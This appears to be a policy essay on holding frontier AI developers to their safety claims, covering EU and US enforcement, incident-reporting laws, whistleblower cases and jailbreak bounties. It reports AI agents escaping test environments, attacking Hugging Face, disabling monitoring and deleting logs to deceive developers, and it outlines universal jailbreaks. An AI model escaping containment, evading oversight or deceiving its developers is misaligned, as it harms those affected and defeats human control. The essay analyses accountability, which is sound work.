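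It would also test the reach of the law, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers think this puts the incidents beyond the Commission's power, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that they could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase would be hard to apply to tests that were meant to keep the agents isolated.

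*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, considers the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents. If the lawyers are right, those rules don't cover the incidents that prompted the question. The AI Office also couldn't punish a developer for failing to contain its unreleased models, even though claims about that containment are the most dangerous ones a developer makes.

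### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the UK's AI Security Institute employ specialists who test frontier models for dangerous abilities. They have relied largely on developers agreeing to give them access. In August 2024, for example, the American centre's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a government review of new frontier models, but Latham & Watkins describe that review as voluntary too.

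Agreements have some advantages over compulsion. A company may show a friendly tester an unfinished model and explain its weaknesses, but would hesitate to do so with an agency that could fine it. Government testers can also use classified knowledge. A private auditor may not know which details of a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, and the people who know often can't tell the auditor.

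The developer decides what to offer an institute for testing. If an institute published a harsh report on one model, the developer might give it a week with the next one instead of two months. The institute can't make the developer change anything, so a warning may only embarrass the developer. Outsiders also learn little when an institute doesn't report on a model, because they can't tell whether the institute was never offered the model, ran out of time or found something it couldn't publish. Institutes could reduce this uncertainty without any new law by listing the models they asked to test, how long they had and what access the developer refused.

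### Expertise, capture, politics and secrecy

Agencies, like auditors, compete with AI companies for the same few experts. *Trust but Verify*, a report on SB 53, credits 18 writers and advisers. One has since joined California's emergency office, one has joined Anthropic and one has joined OpenAI. The sample is tiny, but it shows how a state may soon lose a good adviser to a company it oversees.

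However, an agency doesn't need as many experts as a developer employs, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and the Commission can bring in outside specialists for a particular model. Speed may be a bigger problem than staff size. In December, the Commission was still reading replies about incidents from the summer, and developers had released new models in the meantime.

Staff movement also raises the risk of capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. An official who hopes to work for B may be reluctant to embarrass it. The EU's rules address part of this problem. Before appointing an expert to test a model, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and any owners, managers, staff or resources the expert shares with them. The expert must declare interests and remain independent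 throughout the appointment.

The rules cover what happens next in much less detail. If one of B's outside advisers on the case takes a job with B or a competitor within three years, the adviser must tell the Commission. The regulation has no equivalent rule for the experts who tested B's model, although their duty of confidentiality continues.

Political pressure could make enforcement too harsh or too lenient. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs the White House's AI task force, so the official leading an investigation of two companies also helps run the administration's policy on them. An agency in that position might pursue a company that had annoyed the president or go easy on a useful one. California's attorney general is elected and might benefit from suing an unpopular company.

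Courts provide some protection because a company can challenge the evidence and the penalty, whatever the agency's motives. They help far less when an agency chooses not to act, because a judge usually has no decision to review. Having several authorities helps more with inaction. If the FTC dropped its investigation, California's lawsuit and the Commission's inquiries would continue.

Secrecy is harder to avoid because the Commission has to protect business secrets, and its new regulation doesn't require it to publish the results of a model evaluation. While it assesses the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, outsiders can't tell whether those replies are alarming or reassuring. The public has to trust the agency instead of the company. That is still an improvement, because the agency doesn't profit from the model, but it would be a bigger improvement if the agency published its conclusions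 and left out only the dangerous details.

### Public testing and private audits

Unlike a private auditor, an agency doesn't need B's permission to inspect, and it doesn't let B choose who does the work. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the 60 experts the EU appointed with METR's investigation, which used credits from OpenAI. B could object to one of the Commission's experts and give reasons, but the Commission would decide.

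Private investigators have nonetheless told the public more about the Hugging Face incident so far than oversight agencies have. METR published a detailed account in August, while the Commission had only requested information by early December. METR could start quickly because OpenAI invited it, and it could say publicly what it had and hadn't been able to check. But California's subpoenas produced the count of more than 80 losses of control, which fell outside the questions METR and OpenAI had agreed on.

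The two kinds of checking would work better together. Private auditors could do the routine yearly work, and an agency could repeat some of their tests and demand any records that a developer refused to show the auditors. The Illinois law takes a first step toward combining them. Within 30 days of receiving an audit report, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency agency. The attorney general, who enforces the law, therefore won't automatically see the full report. The attorney general could try to subpoena the missing passages, but might not know which ones to seek.

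## Incident reporting duties

An agency can't subpoena the records of a failure it doesn't know about. Suppose Company B says that its test environments keep AI agents off the internet, but one of its agents reaches it for an hour. This disproves the claim, but if the agent does no damage outside the test environment, B's staff may be the only people who know. Laws that require developers to report incidents can reveal such failures, but those passed so far miss many of them.

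### Who pays for a report

In their 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues explained that developers rarely share incidents voluntarily because the company that reports a failure suffers the harm, such as bad publicity, while the benefits go to everyone who learns from it. Developers therefore publish mostly good news, which gives regulators and users a skewed picture of the risks.

Suppose ten developers each discover one flaw a year that the other nine also have. Publishing a flaw costs a developer $5 million in lost business and saves each of the others $2 million in damage. If all ten publish, each loses $5 million and saves $18 million. But a developer that stayed silent while the others published would save the $18 million and lose nothing, so without a rule nobody publishes. Hiding the reporter's name might cut the cost of a report to $1 million, but the reporter would still gain nothing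 by filing it. A reporting scheme therefore has to compel reports or offer something in return.

Brundage and colleagues suggested that a neutral third party could collect incident reports under confidentiality agreements and remove the names. Researchers could then search the resulting database for patterns. Brundage and colleagues expected such experiments to inform any later government rules.

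### What counts as an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have. An incident that could have caused harm but didn't is a near miss, such as B's agent escaping and doing nothing. If the agent escaped and wiped a hospital's records, the incident would have caused harm. The flaw that let the agent escape is a hazard, and would be one even if no agent had found it.

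California, New York and Illinois require reports only of a "critical safety incident", which is much narrower. Their laws define it for developers as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
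- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to produce it doesn't count.

Only the deception category can include a near miss. The developer would also probably not have to report an incident in which an agent destroyed $100 million of data without injuring anyone, because property damage counts as catastrophic only above $1 billion.

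The EU's AI Act has no such minimum. Its definition of a "serious incident" covers a single death, serious harm to property, the environment or a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The lost data could therefore qualify in Europe.

#### An escape that harms nobody

If B's agent escapes its test environment and hurts no one, only the deception category could apply. An agent that escaped through an unsecured network connection arguably deceived nobody. If it also deleted the logs of its escape, it did deceive B, but B would still have to decide whether this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and B would be judging its own model with a reason to answer no.

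Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that companies have disclosed dozens of losses of control in recent months. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says it is unclear whether the law required companies to report any of them, including the attack on Hugging Face.

#### A failure during internal use

The state laws cover models that a developer uses only in-house, and the official report form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Whether an incident must be reported still depends on the type of failure. B would not have to report that an in-house agent deleted six months of its research by mistake, but it would probably have to report that the agent secretly disabled the monitoring B relies on to catch sabotage.

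Europe's position is less clear. The preamble to the AI Act says that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that writes code for B's commercial products might be essential to them, while one that runs experiments might not be.

#### A theft of model weights

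A theft of model weights disproves the claim "our weights are secure." But the state laws require B to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. That might happen months later, when a criminal uses the stolen model, and B might never connect the harm to the theft. By then the authorities would also have lost their best chance to recover the copy or warn likely victims.

The same California law has a second definition of "critical safety incident" in the part that protects employees who raise concerns. That definition includes thefts of model weights that cause property damage, so the same theft can be a critical safety incident in one part of the law and not in another.

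In Europe, developers that follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days. On this point, the code is more useful than the American laws.

### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same | Same | Serious incident |
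| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
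| Public access to reports | Exempt from records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Officials must protect confidential information |
| First official summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 | None scheduled |

The 24-hour reports go to whichever authority is appropriate for the emergency, such as the police. California's reporting duty is already in force. New York's starts on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026).

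*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the 72-hour deadline as markedly different from California's law. The event that starts the reporting period matters as much as its length. Suppose B's staff notice on 1 March that an agent seems to have disabled its monitoring, and B's investigators confirm it on 20 March. In Illinois, B's report is due on 4 March if the early signs were enough for a reasonable belief. In California, B could argue that it didn't discover the incident until the investigators confirmed it, which would give it until 4 April.

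Reports filed quickly contain little information. The state forms cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer may correct its report later, but New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) doesn't require it to, and neither do the other two states' laws, so a mistaken first account could stay on file permanently. The European Code calls for an analysis of the cause, regular updates and a final report after the developer has resolved the incident.

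California's law requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its fines apply only to large ones. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that hid an incident would break the law but owe nothing under its penalty clause.

The public will see very little of what developers file. CalMatters (2025) reported that the contents would go to California's legislators and governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. The emergency office could eventually see less as well, because it may let developers follow a federal reporting rule at least as strict as California's, even if that rule doesn't require them to send anything to the state.

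Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The Illinois General Assembly's law, like those of the other two states, requires officials to review developers' reports but not the public's.

### How aviation gets people to report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance to land. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA pilots.

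The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the scheme to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, as it is called, has received more than two million reports since 1976 from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

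NASA removes the names from each report before adding it to its database, and returns the part that identifies the reporter as proof of filing. A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA later discovers it independently. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. NASA's analysts warn the industry about urgent hazards, and NASA publishes a monthly bulletin and a searchable database, so pilots can see that reports are used.

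Wei and Heim call the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator. They compared reporting schemes in nine industries and found that few were meant both to learn from failures and to punish them, because fines discourage people from volunteering information. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that would make their own oversight look bad.

The state AI laws differ from the aviation model. Illinois developers must send reports to the attorney general, the only official who can fine them. The California agency that receives reports can't impose fines, but it can pass them to other state agencies, and the law gives no immunity to those who report. The duty to report also falls on companies, whereas a pilot can report without asking the airline. A company's lawyers are likely to check its report for anything a plaintiff could use before it is sent.

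### How much goes unreported

Studies of other fields suggest that reporting systems can miss most failures. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen et al., 2011) examined 795 patients' records from three American hospitals and, by combining several methods, found 393 cases in which medical care had harmed a patient. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had detected four of these.

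Legal duties reduce underreporting of incidents but don't eliminate it. Since 2015, American employers have had to report every amputation and every work injury that puts someone in hospital, usually within 24 hours. They reported more than 10,000 severe injuries in the first year, but David Michaels, who then ran the federal workplace safety agency, estimated in *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2016) that perhaps half or more went unreported. Underreporting could be worse in AI, because an agent's deception is far harder to recognise than an amputation. On the other hand, there are only a few frontier developers to watch, and they have large legal departments.

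A company can also file a report on time but leave out the most serious facts. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the federal road safety regulator didn't mention the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. That crash happened on a public street and put a woman in hospital. Outsiders would be much less likely to notice an omission in a report about an AI agent running on the developer's own computers.

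### What a low count can't show

Anyone can search several public collections of AI failures, including the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incident Monitor. They show what kinds of harm occur, such as fraud with faked voices or discriminatory decisions. But they depend heavily on news coverage and public submissions, so they rarely include a developer's internal failures before the developer discloses them. Wei and Heim add that the entries often lack the information engineers would need to prevent a repeat.

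Even experts reading the same entries may disagree about how severe an incident was. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample was tiny, but a chart of "severe AI incidents per year" depends on who rates them.

No official count of critical safety incidents exists yet. California's first summary could list none even though companies have already disclosed dozens of escapes, because the law may not have required them to report any of these.

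Car crash reports are an early example of how official counts can mislead. In June 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published the first ten months of mandatory reports on crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Tesla had reported 273 of the 392 crashes and Honda 90. The agency warned against using these figures to compare manufacturers. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they transmitted crash data automatically, while some competitors might learn of a crash only if the owner complained.

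The number of incidents a developer reports depends on how many failures happen, how many it notices and how many of those it reports. Suppose Company A has 10 failures, notices 9 and reports all 9, while Company B has 60, notices 6 and reports 3. Judged by report counts, B looks three times as safe as A, even though it has six times as many failures. A rising count can also mean that a company has improved its monitoring.

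Brundage and colleagues recognised that sharing incidents would show that a company finds and admits some failures, but that outsiders would need other evidence to know whether it had shared every incident. An auditor could get some of this evidence by staging 20 harmless escapes and counting how many the company's monitoring detects.

Another method estimates how many failures went unnoticed by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose B's staff find 12 failures, its software finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The staff noticed 4 of the software's 10, or 40%. If they also noticed 40% of all failures, there were about 30 in total. Staff and software together found 18, so both missed about 12. The number missed is probably higher, because a failure that is hard for people to spot may be hard for software too.

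### Whether to widen the duty

California may soon require more reports. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends expanding incident reporting. A bill Bauer-Kahan introduced in December would require developers to disclose losses of control and would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one.

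There is a strong case for including near misses, because waiting for injuries defeats much of the purpose of a warning system. However, a broad duty could overwhelm the emergency office with trivial reports, since a developer may run thousands of agents that break small rules every day. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* treats how to sort incident information as a choice California still has to make. The state could ask for immediate reports of escapes, thefts of model weights and attempts to disable monitoring, and for quarterly totals of less serious incidents.

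### Anonymity or names

Anonymity works in aviation partly because there are so many pilots. With half a dozen frontier developers, removing a company's name may not hide its identity. A summary of an incident in which one developer's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models would identify OpenAI to anyone who had followed the news. California's emergency office has to publish "anonymized and aggregated" information, so it may have to remove the details that other developers could learn from.

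Naming companies in incident reports lets others hold them to their claims. Other developers can learn from an anonymous report that a type of safeguard fails, but B's customers can't learn from it that B's safeguard failed. Naming may also lead readers to punish the company with the best monitoring. In the example above, customers who saw only the named totals would leave A for B.

In aviation, NASA collects reports of near misses in confidence, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes reports that name the airline. AI regulators could similarly name developers whose models cause harm and let a neutral body collect reports of near misses in confidence. This division would suit frontier AI less well than aviation, because catastrophes are rare and near misses may be the only evidence that a developer's safety claims are false. The neutral body could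 announce when a developer's confidential reports contradicted its public claims, but developers would then have less reason to report honestly.

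## Employees and outside researchers who test or contradict a claim

A developer decides whether a failure is serious enough to report. If it decides that an AI agent's escape doesn't qualify, only the engineers who saw it happen can dispute that. Outside researchers can also contradict a developer by breaking safeguards it has described as strong. Neither group has much reason to try. An engineer may lose a job and shares worth millions of dollars, and a researcher may work unpaid for weeks and then lose the account needed to continue.

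### What whistleblower protection has to cover

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people who report wrongdoing or danger. Their value depends on whom they protect, what those people may report, who may receive the report and what happens to an employer that retaliates.

Suppose a tester at B knows that the model solved 60 hacking exercises and that B published a score of 40. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the tester can report a suspected breach. The tester needs only reasonable cause to believe the statement is misleading. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law now protects employees who correct a developer's statements about its safety framework, but only if they go to the authorities.

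This protection comes from California's general whistleblower law, which applies to all employees but not to contractors. That is a large gap, because frontier developers often hire contractors to test their models. Outside evaluation companies get no protection either.

A danger that breaks no law is harder to report. SB 53 protects such reports only when they come from employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks a court could read this to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed who qualifies for protection.

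The danger must also arise from a catastrophic risk. As LawAI notes, a risk of 49 deaths would fall short of California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. To know whether it was safe to report a danger to the state, an engineer would first have to estimate the death toll of an event that has never happened.

| Law | Who can report | What they can report | Outsiders who can receive it |
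|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Violations of law | Government and law enforcement agencies |
| SB 53's additional protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers from catastrophic risk, and violations of SB 53 | The attorney general and federal authorities |
| Illinois's general law | Employees | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to health or safety | Government bodies and courts |
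| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Authorities, and the public in some circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending in Congress) | People who work on AI | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |

Illinois's general whistleblower law has no threshold of 50 deaths, so an employee there could report a danger that threatens only a few people. The EU directive covers more people than the American laws and protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI considers this protection important in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. But the directive would give little protection to an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer fired her for contacting EU officials.

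The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill several gaps in California's law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call Grassley's bill the strongest proposal so far. They particularly like that it would cover dangers that break no law and stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration.

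#### Proving retaliation

Because employers rarely admit to firing someone for reporting a danger, SB 53 puts much of the burden of proof on the developer. Under the text published by FindLaw, an employee must first show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can also intervene before the trial ends, and must consider whether the case would deter other employees from speaking up.

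California can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, about what a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every ten minutes. A lawsuit could cost the company far more, because an employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They have to update the reporter every month and tell their officers and directors about the reports every quarter, except anyone a report accuses. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, counts the secure channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights among the law's strengths. However, LawAI found that an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could follow the procedure,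 lose their anonymity and have no claim under this section.

### Agreements that keep people quiet

Confidentiality agreements forbid employees to reveal what they learned at work, while non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticise the company, even when the criticism uses only public information. Companies have a good case for confidentiality agreements, since an engineer who leaves could otherwise take the design of a new model to a competitor. Non-disparagement agreements are much harder to justify because they protect only the company's reputation.

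In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, Sayidali and colleagues report. Others had signed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was satisfied with the company's safety work or had signed the agreement.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter (full text in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked developers to give up non-disparagement agreements and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent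 organisation with relevant expertise.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making the reports that the law protects. The ban doesn't cover conversations with journalists, academics or independent evaluators, so a developer can still forbid those.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, traces the dismissals to a September article that said the design of OpenAI's Astra model improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal,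 an encrypted messaging app.

The team found that the researchers had exchanged messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and had set them to disappear. Greenblatt was one of the three outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The company had some reason to worry about leaks, because only weeks earlier an OpenAI engineer had been under arrest on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

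The safety researchers OpenAI fired deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes a letter in which the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

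Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule while trying to help outsiders check OpenAI's work, and OpenAI may have enforced that rule more eagerly because it disliked what they were doing. The public can't tell, because OpenAI hasn't said what information it believes the researchers mishandled. The disappearing messages hurt everyone, including the researchers, who may have lost records that could clear them.

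The dispute also shows how hard it can be to separate a trade secret from safety evidence. Evaluators need to know whether Astra's design hides the reasoning that OpenAI's staff rely on to catch misbehaviour. A rule that keeps competitors from learning how the design improves performance can easily suppress that information too.

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked the company to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Their letter cited a New York Times report that two other employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives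 reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Those two employees had evidence against OpenAI's assurances about its testing before anyone outside the company did.

#### Whether the law protects talking to an evaluator

California's law would probably not protect an employee for telling METR about a danger. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and certain colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. California's general law adds other government agencies. METR is a private non-profit, so neither law lists it as a recipient, even when the developer has invited it to investigate. The federal bill's list of outside recipients is also limited to public officials.

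Suppose an employee tells both her manager and METR that B's safeguards fail, and B fires her. The law protects her report to her manager, so she could argue that it contributed to her dismissal. B could answer that it would have fired her anyway for speaking to METR without permission, and it would probably win if it had clear evidence of that.

Whether a disclosure is safe depends on its contents as well as its recipient. A general conversation about monitoring AI reasoning may reveal neither a violation of SB 53 nor a specific danger of catastrophe. If the three OpenAI researchers shared only material of that kind, telling even the attorney general might not have been safe.

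Legislators could add accredited auditors and evaluators to the list of recipients, as the 2024 letter in effect asked developers to do voluntarily. Developers would object that this gives more people access to their secrets, but a confidentiality agreement can forbid evaluators to pass on a model's design while allowing them to report that a safety claim is false. Evaluators also need this change because their interviews with staff are much less useful if the staff know that a frank answer could get them fired.

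### Red teams and bounties

Outsiders can attack a developer's products, even though they usually can't see its records. In red teaming, people act as attackers and try to make a system fail. A developer can use its own staff, hire specialists or invite volunteers. In a bug bounty, a developer offers to pay people who report qualifying flaws. Software companies have used both for many years to find security problems.

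In their 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers use red teaming to show they were paying attention to how people could misuse their systems. They also recommended trying bounties for finding bias and safety flaws, because people outside a company had too little incentive to look for such flaws and no formal process for reporting them. A security researcher who found a stolen password knew whom to contact and might earn a reward, but a researcher who found that a hiring system rejected women had no such contact or prospect of a reward.

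An outsider's successful attack can be unusually strong evidence, because it doesn't depend on what the developer chooses to disclose. If a developer says nobody can make its model explain how to produce a nerve agent, one person who does so refutes the claim. A claim that the safeguards fail in fewer than 1% of attempts is harder to refute this way, since a single success is consistent with it.

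#### What developers have tried

In 2021, Twitter ran one of the first bias bounties, for the algorithm that cropped photographs. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered pictures of faces and showed that the algorithm tended to favour people who looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that it disadvantaged people with white hair and favoured English text over Arabic. The top prize was only $3,500, yet entrants found problems that Twitter's own published tests had missed.

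Since then, large AI developers have concentrated on jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on a whole set of forbidden questions.

| Programme | Offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | $3,500 top prize for showing bias in photo cropping | Several kinds of bias |
| Anthropic, private test of new safeguards | Up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that answered ten forbidden questions | None, after 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours |
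| Anthropic, public test, February 2025 | Up to $20,000 for beating eight levels with a universal jailbreak | Four people beat all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI, test of GPT-5, 2025 | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that answered ten biology and chemistry questions | Participants had to keep their findings confidential |

Anthropic's two tests show that an unclaimed prize doesn't prove universal jailbreaks are nearly impossible. Private testers spent 3,000 hours without finding one, but public testers found one within a week. The tests used different questions, so the results don't show that the public testers were better.

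Anthropic paid $55,000 after the public test, in which 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours. That averages about $15 an hour, and most participants received nothing. People have other reasons to join, such as curiosity and reputation, but a skilled attacker who cares about money may find a buyer who pays more.

OpenAI required applicants to its GPT-5 bounty to sign an agreement to keep their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found confidential. OpenAI had good reason to keep a working jailbreak for biological questions off the internet. But the agreement also stopped participants from telling the public how strong the safeguards were, so the bounty could help OpenAI repair its model without helping anyone else check OpenAI's claims. A better rule would keep the method secret but require OpenAI to publish the number of testers, the hours they spent and how many succeeded.

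### Why researchers need a safe harbour

Researchers who test a system without the developer's invitation take a larger risk than those who are invited. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, which anyone testing the safeguards has to do. The developer may close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. In late 2023, for example, the artist Reid Southen tested whether Midjourney would reproduce images from films, and the company banned him.

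The terms have a legitimate purpose, because a company can't easily distinguish a researcher asking about nerve agents from a terrorist asking the same question. They also give the company a convenient way to stop tests that might embarrass it. Even if the company never uses them that way, a university lawyer may advise a researcher not to start testing.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to close their accounts for that research. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is of little use to someone who has lost access to the model.

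The hard part is keeping criminals from claiming to be researchers. Universities or another trusted body could vouch for people in advance, which works well for academics but leaves out the talented amateur who finds a flaw by accident. A developer could also judge people afterwards by their conduct. Someone who reported the flaw promptly, took no customer's data and didn't publish instructions for causing harm would have a good case for getting a closed account back. Ideally, someone outside the team that closed the account would make that decision.

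Europe's Code of Practice includes a limited safe harbour. Developers that sign it promise to give independent evaluators free access to their models after release, and not to retaliate over tests or publications that follow certain rules. Developers normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. But each developer sets the criteria for choosing among applicants, so researchers it doesn't choose may have no protection.

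### A shared channel for flaws

A flaw in one company's model often exists in others. Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used freely available models to find strings of text that bypassed safeguards, and some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. A researcher who found such a flaw today might have to contact half a dozen companies, each with its own form, rules and definition of a flaw. One company might offer a reward for the report, while another might threaten to close the researcher's account.

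In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a common system based on how the software industry handles security flaws. In outline, it would work as follows:

1. The researcher fills in a standard report that identifies the model and version, describes how to reproduce the flaw and explains who could suffer harm.
2. A central body checks the report and sends it in confidence to every developer whose model may have the flaw.
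3. The developers get a fixed period to respond.
4. The body or the researcher then publishes the finding, leaving out details that would mainly help attackers.

Without a deadline, a developer could bury a report. Deadlines are harder to set for AI than for ordinary software because a programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, while a developer may know of no reliable way to remove a jailbreak without making the model refuse many harmless requests. Publishing the attack after 90 days could therefore expose a flaw that still works, but saying nothing would let the developer keep advertising safeguards it knows are weak. The central body could publish that the safeguards had failed, and how badly, without publishing the attack.

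It would also hold a collection of working attacks on the most capable models, which would be an attractive target for thieves. But each developer already keeps such a collection, and a shared one would at least let companies learn from one another's failures.

### What testers miss and employees get wrong

Bounties mainly find the flaws they pay for. When OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023, it offered up to $20,000 for problems such as exposed customer data but excluded jailbreaks and harmful answers. The programme could find a serious weakness in OpenAI's website but was not designed to test whether ChatGPT was safe. A bounty for jailbreaks about biological weapons won't reveal that a model gives worse medical advice to poor people. Companies can choose a narrow target and still advertise that outsiders tested their model.

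Invited testers depend on what the developer shows them. The developer might give them a version with stricter filters than the one customers will get, or only three days to test it. Testers should publish these conditions with their results, as METR did after its investigation, and say whether the developer had the power to approve the text.

Large public exercises can take testing out of a developer's control without making the developer's claims easier to check. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, more than 2,000 people attacked models from eight companies. The organisers did not tell them which company had made which model. Hiding the names probably helped persuade rival companies to take part, but nobody could use the results to refute a particular company's statements.

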